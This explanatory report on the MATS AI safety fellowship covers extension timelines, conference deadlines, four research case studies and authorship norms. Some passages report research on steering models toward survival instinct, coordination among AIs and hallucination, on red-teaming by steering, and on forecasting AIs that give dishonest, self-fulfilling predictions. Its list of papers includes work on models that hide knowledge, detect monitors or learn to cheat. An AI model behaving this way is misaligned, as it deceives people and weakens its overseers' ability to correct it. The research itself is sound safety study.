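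In MATS's retrospective, almost all fellows in the 2024 extension said they had wanted to stay because they were excited to continue their research. After ten weeks, they generally felt that they had only just built up momentum and were "far from having strong results for publication". Many said the extension was often the only phase in which they produced work that outsiders could readily judge. Only about half of the 36 fellows answered each of MATS's two surveys, and people who chose to stay were more likely than others to have unfinished projects. Even so, their account fits the timetable, and about three-quarters of extension fellows eventually published something.

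Getting into the extension has become simpler. In 2024 MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, considering the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan and whether the fellow had obtained outside funding. MATS now pays for the extension itself and decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. A fellow whose project failed for good reasons therefore depends heavily on the mentor to explain why.

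Fellows in the extension have fewer events to attend and usually get less time with their mentors. This leaves more time for experiments but makes it easier to lose focus. Some fellows in 2024 struggled with motivation. About a third of fellows produced less than they had aimed to, a third met their goals, and a third exceeded them.

### Writing and submitting

Fellows usually need another round of experiments to turn results into a paper, for example to add baselines or to check that the effect appears in more than one model. Mentors and research managers comment on drafts. The fellow and mentor then choose a main-track submission, a workshop, a preprint, a forum post, or some combination of these.

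Conference deadlines often determine when this happens. The 2024 extension began on April 1, and papers were due on May 22 for NeurIPS and May 29 for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. MATS says that such deadlines tend to shape what extension fellows focus on, and research managers make a particular effort to help with submissions. A fellow who had started in January had 19 weeks before the NeurIPS deadline, almost twice the length of the main program.

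Some fellows still planned badly. MATS noticed that they tended to focus on hands-on tasks and thought many would have benefited from planning backward from a deadline and setting intermediate milestones. It therefore considered adding optional milestones to later extensions.

LASR Labs fits the whole process into one program. Participants evaluate a handful of projects in an introductory week, state their preferences and join a team. According to *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open*, they then have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The team shares the work, and a preprint or workshop paper is an acceptable result. A MATS fellow working alone toward a main-track paper has more to do, without a team to share the work.

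### A calendar for one fellow

The timetable below uses a fellow from the autumn 2026 cohort as an example. The ICML dates come from ICML's page for 2027. ICML has confirmed the conference dates but has not yet issued its call for papers or confirmed its deadlines, so the submission and decision dates could change. For the following NeurIPS, NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* lists only "Europe". The estimates for that conference assume the 2026 schedule, when abstracts were due on May 4, papers on May 6 and decisions on September 24.

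| Date | Event | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| September 28, 2026 | Main program begins | Official |
| Week of October 5 | Fellows in the Anthropic-led stream get their projects | Official |
| About November 1 | Research plan due | Estimate, halfway through |
| December 4 | Main program ends | Official |
| About December 18 | Extension begins | Approximate |
| January 14, 2027 | ICML abstracts due | Listed, could change |
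| January 22 | ICML papers due | Listed, could change |
| May 3 | ICML decisions | Listed, could change |
| Early May | NeurIPS abstracts and papers due | Estimate from 2026 |
| August 2–4 | ICML main conference, Rio de Janeiro | Official |
| Late September | NeurIPS decisions | Estimate from 2026 |
| December | NeurIPS conference | Estimate from 2026 |

Fellows have seven weeks between the end of the main program and the ICML deadline, but these include the gap before the extension and the winter holidays. The extension provides about five weeks. The 2026 deadline was January 28, which gives this cohort six fewer days than last year's schedule would have. ICML is realistic for fellows who had solid results by late November. Most others will probably need to wait for NeurIPS, which would give them about 31 weeks from their first day.

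A fellow who submits a paper to ICML in January gets a decision about seven months after the fellowship began and presents the paper after about ten. Waiting for NeurIPS instead pushes the decision to about a year and the presentation to more than 14 months. The fellow can post a preprint much earlier for other researchers to read, but an employer who wants to see an accepted paper has to wait for the conference's decision.

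According to MATS's job advertisement *Extension Program Manager*, fellows typically have at least one publication at a major machine learning conference by the end of the extension. A six-month extension starting in mid-December ends in mid-June. By then, this fellow could have a main-track acceptance from ICML but not from NeurIPS. A 12-month extension would also cover the NeurIPS decision.

Workshop decisions come faster. For NeurIPS 2026, the suggested deadline for workshop papers was August 29 and organizers had to announce decisions by September 29, so authors waited about a month, compared with 20 weeks for the main track.

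If ICML rejects the January submission, the fellow will have almost no time to revise it for NeurIPS. On the 2026 schedule, NeurIPS abstracts would be due the day after ICML's decisions, and full papers two days after that. Authors see their ICML reviews before the decision, so a sensible fellow would start revising as soon as the reviews looked bad. The next cohort, Winter 2027, starts on January 19, only three days before the ICML deadline. A NeurIPS deadline in early May would leave those fellows less than four weeks after their main program ends on April 10.

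## Four ideas followed from forum post to paper

Public posts, comments and drafts show what researchers had to add, fix or give up to turn four ideas from MATS's early cohorts into papers. The ideas date from 2022 to 2024, so the methods are no longer new. Acknowledgements and affiliation lists connect all four papers to MATS. Three appeared at conferences, and one is still a preprint.

### Steering GPT-2 with two words

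A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes for each token a long list of numbers called activations. In spring 2023, a group led by Alex Turner, who also mentored MATS fellows, changed a model's behavior by adding to these numbers while the model was running.

The researchers ran GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and recorded the activations at an early layer. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by five, and added the result to the model's activations while it completed the sentence "I hate you because". The model then called the reader a wonderful person, instead of continuing with an insult as it had without the addition.

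Turner's group posted this on the Alignment Forum in May 2023, along with many similar examples. They said they had shown the best of three attempts, and they described failures, such as an hour spent failing to find an addition that would make the model talk in French. They also measured some effects. For example, an addition about weddings helped the model predict text about weddings without making it worse at predicting other text.

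Three months later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) released a preprint, *Activation Addition*, which lists Ulisse Mini's affiliation as MATS. They announced it in another post, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization*, and described the difference from the original post as "a few systematic tests". One of these measured how much the method slows a model down. The researchers timed 100 ordinary runs against runs that used the method, and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds. Few forum readers would have minded if this test had been left out, but a reviewer could reasonably ask for it, since the method's main attraction was that it took little compute.

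Even a few tests can take a long time. In *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, Gavin Leech, one of seven authors, records 190 hours on the paper, or nearly five full-time weeks. Leech's page links to ICLR reviews but still lists the paper as a preprint.

### Steering Llama 2

Nina Panickssery, a fellow in the summer 2023 cohort under Evan Hubinger, applied the idea to a more useful problem, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy). In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (July 28, 2023), Panickssery described making a steering vector (a list of numbers to add to the activations) from questions that Anthropic had written to test for sycophancy. The vector also changed how well the model did on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the model might represent flattery and falsehood in partly the same way.

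By December the project had six authors and a preprint. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair of words with hundreds of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers record the activations at that final letter, subtract, and average over all the pairs:

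v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, answer showing the behavior) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Here N is the number of pairs and a(…) is the list of activations at the chosen layer. To steer the model, they add the vector to the activations h at that layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

new h = h + m × v

The multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative m discourages the behavior. For example, suppose a layer had only two activations, and two pairs of prompts gave differences of (3, 1) and (1, −1). The steering vector would be their average, (2, 0), and a multiplier of 2 would add (4, 0). Averaging over many pairs cancels out what is peculiar to any one question. It was meant to fix the weaknesses of the GPT-2 method, which Panickssery and colleagues said didn't work for every behavior and was sensitive to the exact prompt.

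They tested seven behaviors on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had already trained to be safe and helpful. The table gives results for the larger, 13-billion-parameter model. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behavior, over 50 questions that they had not used to make the vector. The prompt is a system prompt, a standing instruction telling the model to show the behavior.

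| Behavior | Unmodified | Vector only | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
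| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector raised six of the seven scores, and combining the prompt and vector worked best for five behaviors. The exception was sycophancy, the behavior the project started with, where adding the vector lowered the score by 0.03. With only 50 questions, that difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the intended increase.

The researchers also checked whether steering damages the model's general knowledge, using 570 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. They cut each question down to two options, so guessing would give the correct answer a probability of 0.50. The unmodified model gave it an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models averaged between 0.57 and 0.65. Panickssery and colleagues consider this effect minimal, but in the worst case the model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing.

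### What the commenters changed

Turner announced the work on the Alignment Forum in January 2024, in *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*. The post made bolder claims than the final paper. Turner wrote that steering beat few-shot prompting (showing the model some examples first) and supervised finetuning (further training on examples), and that people could get the benefits of all three by combining them.

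Commenters quickly found problems with the comparison to prompting. The examples meant to discourage sycophancy seemed to increase it in the larger model, and one commenter pointed out that an ordinary answer without flattery does little to indicate what the examples are about. Telling the model not to be sycophantic would have been a fairer test. One of the researchers agreed and added that every experiment had used the same system prompt, which asked the model to be honest and could also have distorted the results.

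The later version of the paper compares steering with system prompts that ask for each behavior or its opposite, as in the table above. The comments probably contributed to this change, since the researcher had named the system prompt as something to vary in future. The researchers also used GPT-4 to grade the model's free-form answers, whereas the post had used Claude 2.

The disagreement over finetuning had begun the previous August, in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Turner expected steering to bring some further improvement even after finetuning. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, guessed that Meta hadn't trained against obvious sycophancy and that the problem would go away if it did. When the group ran the experiment, steering and finetuning both reduced sycophancy in free-form answers to about zero, as Greenblatt had guessed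 for finetuning. Turner replied that the experiment could not refute the prediction about combining the methods, because finetuning had left nothing for steering to improve, and offered to repeat it with harder questions.

In the final paper, Panickssery and colleagues report results for all seven behaviors and make a narrower claim. For three behaviors, steering could push the smaller model further than finetuning alone in both directions. For refusal, adding the vector after finetuning the model to refuse lowered GPT-4's average rating from 5.34 to 4.42 instead of raising it. Finetuning the model to choose sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions left its sycophancy rating for free-form answers at zero, and adding the vector didn't raise it. The researchers acknowledge that they had not searched for the best finetuning settings, so the comparison may still favor steering.

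The paper appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. ACL lists it under Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues; Rimsky is Panickssery's earlier surname. Other researchers soon began working with the method. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends it to a model with 70 billion parameters, and *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes rotating the activations instead. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes the method for adding the same amount regardless of how strongly the model already shows the behavior.

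### Sparse autoencoders

The idea behind the next paper came from an interim report posted in December 2022 by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture. The report addressed a problem in interpretability. Researchers would like to explain a neural network one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, called a direction.

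The post *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives the example of a model that might choose the word "prince" because its activations contain two units of a "royal" feature, half a unit of "male" and three of "young". An interpretability researcher sees only the total and has to work out both the features and their amounts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to do this. It takes in a list of activations x, calculates a coefficient for each feature in its dictionary, and adds up the features in those amounts to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes this loss:

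loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the sizes of the coefficients c, where the researcher chooses α. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so the network has to reconstruct each list of activations from only a few features.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. A commenter on the interim report gave the example of a single feature that has to reconstruct the number 2, with α equal to 1. An answer of 2 has no error but a penalty of 2, for a total loss of 2. An answer of 1.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total loss of 1.75, so training favors 1.5 over the correct answer.

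Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* first tested the method on synthetic data. The researchers invented twice as many features as there were dimensions, mixed a few together at a time, and checked whether the autoencoder could recover the originals. To their surprise it could, for values of α across almost a tenfold range. They then tried the method on a small language model they had trained themselves. Nobody knew this model's true features, and the indirect signs of success looked so different from those in the synthetic data that the researchers couldn't tell whether the method had worked. They published anyway so that others could build on the result, and warned readers that it was preliminary and incomplete.

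A post of June 2, 2023, *Replication: Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, confirmed Conjecture's results on synthetic data and shared code that anyone could use, since Conjecture's code was proprietary. Over the next six weeks, one post replicated the method on small language models, another tentatively reported more than 600 features that each had a single meaning, and a third compared the method with alternatives.

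In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Hoagy Cunningham lists MATS among his affiliations, and in the acknowledgements the authors credit the program with helping him greatly. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, supervised the project, which the authors say was motivated by the interim report.

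They trained autoencoders on two existing models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and needed a way to judge thousands of features. They showed GPT-4 five pieces of text in which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in ten other pieces of text. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the third as the letter W and words beginning with it. It described the second as actions by a subject or object, which didn't help GPT-3.5 predict the feature's activity.

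The researchers compared these scores with those for individual dimensions of the activations, random directions, and two standard statistical methods (principal component analysis and independent component analysis). The autoencoder's features were easier to interpret on average, especially in the early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage.

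A feature can be easy to describe without affecting what the model does, so they also ran a causal test. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They changed the model's features one at a time until its prediction resembled the one it made for a sentence with a different name. This took fewer and smaller changes than the same procedure with principal components.

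None of this was in the interim report. The baselines and the causal test turned an interesting observation into a conference paper, because they let readers judge whether sparse autoencoders were better than something simpler. The interim report mainly covered a model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. Cunningham and colleagues got mixed results there, with many features that never became active, and concentrated instead on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

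In the interim report, Conjecture had also found weak evidence of more than 100,000 features in a tiny model, and suggested that extracting features from the largest models might take more computing than training them. Cunningham and colleagues trained an autoencoder in under an hour on one processor and wrote that the method takes far less computing than training the original model. This doesn't settle whether that holds for the largest models, because their dictionaries were much smaller and left a lot out. When they replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

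Sharkey later reviewed the interim report on the forum. He regretted giving the 100,000 figure, because many people had taken it too seriously despite the warnings. He also thought it was silly that the original loss divided the penalty by the number of features, which made good settings harder to find. He recalls that Logan Smith noticed this while working on the paper. Sharkey still thought it had been right to publish early, since Cunningham's team and a team at Anthropic both used the method within a year. By his own rough estimate, the post sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months.

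Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023. The same five people, now listed in a different order as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), published it at ICLR the following May. By October 2026, enough later work had appeared for a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

### Honest forecasts that change the world

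The last of the four ideas is theoretical. Some alignment researchers have proposed building an "oracle", an AI that makes predictions but doesn't act. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson studied a flaw in this plan as MATS fellows under Hubinger (Leo Gao also mentored Hudson). They posted their results in December 2022 as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*.

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is strictly proper if forecasters can expect the highest score only by reporting exactly what they believe. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), one such rule is the quadratic score:

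score = 1 − (p − y)²

The usual proof that a forecaster does best by being honest assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. But if a newspaper's AI predicts a run on a bank, worried readers may withdraw their money and make the run more likely. Treutlein and Hudson therefore wrote the true probability as f(p), a function of the forecast probability p. A forecast is honest in this setting if it is a fixed point, which means that f(p) = p and the probability is still correct after everyone has heard it.

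Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p. A forecast of 80% is honest, because 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its expected score is 0.84. If the AI says 95% instead, the true probability rises to 83.75%. The forecast is off by more than 11 percentage points, but its expected score rises to about 0.851. The AI loses a little for being inaccurate and gains more by making the event easier to predict. An AI trained to maximize this score would therefore give the false forecast, even though only one honest forecast exists and it is easy to find.

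The post shows that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes dishonest, and that under fairly mild assumptions it almost always is. The fellows also calculated how large the error can be. If changing the forecast by one point changes the true probability by at most L points, the quadratic score allows an error of up to L/2, and the commonly used logarithmic score allows about 0.22L. In the bank example L is 0.25, so the quadratic limit is 12.5 percentage points.

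They also found a partial solution, an unusual scoring rule based on an exponential function, which can make the error as small as the designer wants. But the rewards then vary enormously from one forecast to another. The fellows expected versions of their results to hold for questions with more than two possible outcomes, but left this for later.

In May 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues reported in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the extension had only partly worked. When a question has three or more possible outcomes, the solution fails to prevent dishonest forecasts. The researchers proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in that case, and that when the forecast's influence is small, the smallest error anyone can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. This is a serious limitation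 because a useful oracle would have to answer questions with many possible outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues also confirmed a suspicion from the post by proving that, for yes-or-no questions, every scoring rule that guarantees a very small error must have extremely uneven rewards. In their example, a human forecaster would be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half.

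Their simulations also went further than the post's. They generated 1,000 random situations with five possible outcomes and looked for the best-scoring forecast in each, stopping 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, so the error was often large enough to matter. These are still toy situations with a simple relationship between forecast and outcome, and nobody knows how closely real ones resemble them.

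The paper also has a much better account of earlier research. In the original post, the fellows said they knew of no previous work on this exact question and asked readers for suggestions. Alexander Pan told them about performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that affect what they predict. The fellows then added a note to the post acknowledging that most of its results had counterparts there. In the paper, Oesterheld and colleagues explain how their problem differs. They also cite Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), which had shown five months before the post that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. The basic observation therefore wasn't new, but the fellows' results are more general, because Chan looked at yes-or-no questions and particular forms of influence.

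Another part of the paper came from a second forum post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), which suggested training the AI to match the world as it currently is, without giving it credit for changing the world. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% makes the true probability 72.5%. The AI then forecasts 72.5%, which makes the true probability about 78.1%, and further rounds bring both closer to 80%. According to a later note on the post, this material became an appendix, with a short summary in the main text.

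The paper is less dramatic than the first post, which opened with the danger that an AI might make the world more predictable by killing or controlling people. The paper instead discusses an "expert", who could be a person or a machine, and most of the discussion of which honest forecast the expert would prefer is now in an appendix. These changes probably made it easier for reviewers with no interest in AI catastrophe to judge the mathematics.

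Oesterheld and colleagues published the paper in summer 2023 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. According to its acknowledgements, Treutlein and Hudson did most of their work in the fellowship, and MATS's page for the paper lists the same two fellows. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) continues research on the problem.

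### How long it took

| Idea | First forum post | Preprint | Conference | Post to preprint | Post to conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering GPT-2 | May 2023 | August 2023 | None | 3 months | None |
| Steering Llama 2 | July 2023 | December 2023 | ACL, August 2024 | Over 4 months | About 12 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | September 2023 | ICLR, May 2024 | 9 months | 17 months |
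| Honest forecasts | December 2022 | May 2023 | UAI, summer 2023 | 5 months | Under 8 months |

These times depend heavily on how much the researchers had finished before they posted. Treutlein and Hudson's first post already contained theorems, proofs and simulations, while Conjecture's had a clear result only for synthetic data. The work on sparse autoencoders also passed from one group to another, and the new group had to reproduce the first results before going further. The table includes only ideas that became papers, so it can't show how often that happens.

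In three of the four cases, a preprint was available within five months of the first post. Most of the remaining wait was for the conference, and the main ideas were public long before then. The forum was more useful for finding mistakes early. For example, commenters objected to the weak prompting comparison about seven months before ACL.

### A project that stayed on the forum

Panickssery also wrote the 2023 post "Red-teaming language models via activation engineering". People usually red-team a model by searching for prompts that make it misbehave despite its training, which is slow. Panickssery proposed steering the model directly toward bad behavior and seeing how easily it misbehaved.

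Panickssery and colleagues cite this post in the Llama 2 paper and use one of its observations, that a steering vector can also show which words in a text are related to a behavior. But they mention red-teaming only as a possible application, in a paragraph on future work. They suggest that if steering easily triggers a behavior, it may also occur when people use the model.

That "may" is probably why the idea didn't get its own paper. Steering changes a model's activations in ways that perhaps no prompt can, so a model could fail this test and still be safe in ordinary use. To convince reviewers, someone would have to steer many models, attack the same models with prompts, and check whether the steering results predicted the prompting results. A forum post could present the idea without that experiment.

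## Who is named as author

On most machine learning papers, the first author did most of the work, the last author usually supervised it, and the people in between contributed less than the first. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) supports the claim about first authors. It covers 76,749 computer science papers from 1994 to 2020 and estimates how much each author wrote from the custom commands in the papers' source files. The estimates were highest for first authors and fell with each later position. This method captures writing better than ideas, so a supervisor who shaped a project entirely in conversation would look like a minor contributor.

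Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically instead, according to *Every Author as First Author* (2023), so the order of names on a paper from a theory stream may not reflect how much each person contributed.

Authors who did similar amounts of work can share first place, which they mark with an asterisk and an "equal contribution" note. One name still comes first on the page, and people use that name when they cite the paper. Levenstein Lab's *Authorship Guidelines*, written for a university research group, warn that some readers don't treat authors who share first place as equals, but add that the second of them still gets more credit than an ordinary second author.

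### What a contribution statement adds

Some papers also include a contribution statement, a short section describing what each person did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The researchers developed a way to stop models from learning to cheat on their training tasks. They confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters.

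Jake Ward and Shawn Hu, both MATS fellows, share first authorship. They chose the author order at random, according to a footnote. Ward ran the first experiments and developed the core method, Hu built the infrastructure for the larger experiments, and both helped write the paper. Aria Wong, another fellow, helped early on with the training tasks, and Nathan Hu of Stanford contributed to discussions. Bryce Woodworth of MATS provided "research management and support". Alexander Matt Turner and Alex Cloud jointly advised the project, and Cloud also helped write the paper and "suggested the initial research direction".

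A reader could not tell from the author list alone where the idea came from. Cloud was first author of the 2024 paper that introduced the underlying technique, and Turner was last author. Two years later, Cloud was last author, and two newcomers led the work to apply the technique to much larger models.

MATS does not appear to publish authorship rules, so mentors and fellows have to decide who is named themselves. Apart Research, an AI safety organization with its own fellowship, has published *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* that match kinds of contribution to positions in the author list, though it decides each case separately. It expects every paper to have a contribution section, because a middle author who built all the infrastructure would otherwise have no way to prove it to an employer.

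### Eleven MATS papers

The table covers all ten papers dated October 2026 on MATS's research page, plus the only 2025 paper among the six at the top. It is only an illustration, since MATS chose what to put on the page and one month may be unusual. The papers have ten different last authors, so they probably represent several streams. An asterisk marks anyone MATS lists as a fellow on that paper. A dash means MATS's page does not give the information, though the paper may.

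| Subject | First author | Last author | Authors | Sharing first place | Credited with the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI training from power use | Tom Kimpson* | Emlyn Graham* | 3 | – | – |
| Models that withhold knowledge | Lennart Finke* | Mary Phuong | 7 | 3 | Nobody |
| Privacy of synthetic medical records | Zihao Zhao* | Dylan Sam | 6 | – | – |
| How AI could enable terrorism | Stephen Casper | Elise Racine | 6 | – | – |
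| Models' control of their own activations | Davide Baldelli* | Damiano Fornasiere | 4 | – | – |
| Removing learned cheating | Jake Ward* | Alex Cloud | 7 | 2 | Alex Cloud |
| Agents' sense of time | Michael Ofengenden* | Maksym Andriushchenko | 2 | – | – |
| Limits of power measurements | Tom Kimpson* | Emlyn Graham* | 3 | – | – |
| Models noticing that a monitor has intervened | Joachim Schaeffer* | Roland S. Zimmermann | 7 | – | – |
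| Auditing models for hidden behaviors | Abhay Sheshadri | Rowan Wang | 11 | – | – |
| Misalignment from narrow training (2025) | Jan Betley | Owain Evans | 8 | – | – |

A fellow is first author on eight of the eleven papers. On the other three, fellows joined larger projects that someone else led. Daniel Tan is second of eight authors on the 2025 paper, and the two fellows on the auditing paper are third and sixth of eleven. These fellows can list the paper on a CV, but their position in the author list does not show that they can lead research.

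The last author is a less reliable guide to who supervised the work. Both papers about power measurements list a fellow last and Mauricio Baker, the only author who is not a fellow, in the middle. Casper, who mentored for MATS in winter 2023–24, is first author of the terrorism paper, and its last author appears to be a MATS research manager.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide some of the security flaws they find in code, so that other researchers can practice extracting the information. Three fellows share first authorship. Each can truthfully claim a first-author paper, although most citations will name only Finke.

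### What fellows and mentors gain

Fellows want to be first author because employers and PhD programs read it as evidence that someone can carry a project through. One former fellow told MATS that the skills and workshop paper from the program "led directly" to a job in alignment. According to Rocket and colleagues, mentors in winter 2023–24 judged that 43 of 56 fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. The mentors had chosen those fellows, and their forecast doesn't show how many went on to write such a paper.

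Mentors earn their place on a paper mainly by giving their time. A typical mentor that winter had about three fellows and spent roughly two hours a week on each. That comes to perhaps six hours a week, or less if they met as a group, not counting any time spent reading drafts alone.

Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what this time displaced. Almost all of them (95%) said that taking one more fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows. When asked about the fellows they already had, 74% said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and 26% said they would have spent some of the time on projects they could not fit in during the program.

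Mentors get research help in return, but less than many hope for. Far fewer reported progress on their own agenda than had expected it. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mostly to first-time mentors who expected too much from ten weeks. More mentors than expected said they had helped new researchers and gained mentoring experience. On average, they thought their mentoring had improved by 18%. One mentor considered this experience more important than the research, and estimated that it had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months.

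Some mentors' research benefited greatly. One credited the program with an entire line of work on steering vectors. Another said a project on testing interpretability methods would not have happened without it. Vanessa Kosoy had hired a researcher from an earlier cohort to work on her agenda. We can learn little from these answers about researchers who decided mentoring wasn't worth it, because they all come from people who had agreed to mentor.

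The mentor and the fellow can usually both get the place they want in the author order. An established mentor gains little from being first and can take last place without disadvantaging the fellow. Disputes are more likely between two fellows who both want to be first, or between a fellow and a junior mentor who still needs first-author papers.

### Hard cases

Conferences give only general guidance on who should be an author. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* limits authorship to people who made a "significant contribution", without defining that phrase, and tells authors to thank other contributors in the final version. Every author must also have seen and approved the manuscript.

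Under this rule, if a mentor supplied the idea but little supervision, their claim to authorship depends on how developed the idea was. A mentor who proposed a specific hypothesis and the experiment to test it has shaped the whole paper, while for one who offered a sentence in a list of possible topics, an acknowledgement would seem enough. This case is plausible, since former fellows told MATS that the less useful mentors were generally those with very little time or experience. Cloud's place in the author list of the paper by Ward and colleagues is easier to justify, because Cloud also advised the fellows and helped with the writing.

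Rocket and colleagues note that fellows sometimes hide problems from their mentors, who help decide whether they can continue in the program. For the same reason, fellows may find it hard to object to an undeserving co-author. Levenstein Lab repeats the standard advice to discuss authorship early, ideally when a project begins, which is easier than arguing over a finished manuscript.

ICML does not allow changes to the author list after the abstract deadline, which is a problem for fellows who join a project during the extension. If ICML keeps this rule, a fellow from the autumn 2026 cohort who joins at the start of the extension will have less than four weeks to make a significant contribution before the deadline. Someone who joins after the deadline can be thanked in the acknowledgements but not named as an author, even if they run the experiments that satisfy the reviewers.

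Author lists often grow before that deadline. At its March 2026 symposium, MATS credited a talk on uncovering models' hidden tendencies to two fellows, Jo Jiao and Boyd Kane. The resulting paper has six authors, including another fellow, Elizabeth Donoway. People also leave projects before the end. Neuromatch, which runs online research programs for scholars, includes wording in its *Publication and Presentation Policy* for thanking them for their early help.

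Papers differ most in whether they name research managers, who do not direct the science, as authors. The paper on cheating lists Woodworth as an author for research management and support. Finke and colleagues instead use their acknowledgements to thank Ning Yang, who appears to be the research manager listed as Ning on MATS's staff page. Judging by the first names on that page, three of the eleven papers in the table have research managers as authors.

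Editing a draft or holding weekly meetings about deadlines would probably not be enough to meet ICML's standard for authorship. But some research managers have PhDs or years of research experience, and may help design a study or analyze its results. When they do, that work should be described in a contribution statement. Adding a name to the middle of the author list has almost no effect on the first author, so fellows have little reason to refuse, which makes it easy to name people who don't meet the standard.

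Someone outside the program whose forum post led to a paper is normally entitled to a citation, but to authorship only if they also worked on the paper. For example, three people wrote the forum report behind the paper on sparse autoencoders, but only Lee Sharkey, who also supervised the project, is named as an author of the paper.

ICML requires authors to cite work that they used and publications that significantly influenced theirs. They need not discuss work that appeared less than two months before the paper deadline, unless the two sets of authors overlap. This exemption is for people who reached similar ideas independently, and it would not excuse a fellow who took the idea from a recent post. Reviewers would have trouble telling whether the fellow had done so, so the forum author depends largely on the fellow's honesty.

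### Affiliations and paper counts

A program's name appears in a paper's affiliation line, where each author lists one or more institutions. Ward, Shawn Hu, Wong and Woodworth list only MATS, while Cloud lists Anthropic. The three fellows who share first authorship on the paper by Finke and colleagues each list a university as well as MATS. Both papers also acknowledge funding from MATS.

Apart Research requires its fellows to list Apart as at least a secondary affiliation on any paper that results directly from their project there. NeurIPS (2026) also requires authors to keep their affiliations up to date in an online profile, which it uses to identify conflicts of interest with reviewers.

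In its analysis of publication records, MATS describes its tracker, which lists each fellow's paper and citation counts. A paper can count even if its first page doesn't mention MATS. The counts also ignore author order. MATS's research page includes a 2023 paper on sycophancy by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and 17 others, and Tong was the only fellow among them.

These papers help MATS recruit. One notice to applicants gave the program what MATS called an "org h-index" of 37, meaning that 37 of its papers had at least 37 citations each. A paper counts equally toward that figure whether a fellow led it or one fellow appears in the middle of the author list. Anthropic or a university can also count the same paper, so adding up institutions' totals would exaggerate how much research they produced. Adding up the entries in MATS's tracker would also exaggerate output, since the paper by Finke and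 colleagues belongs in three fellows' records.

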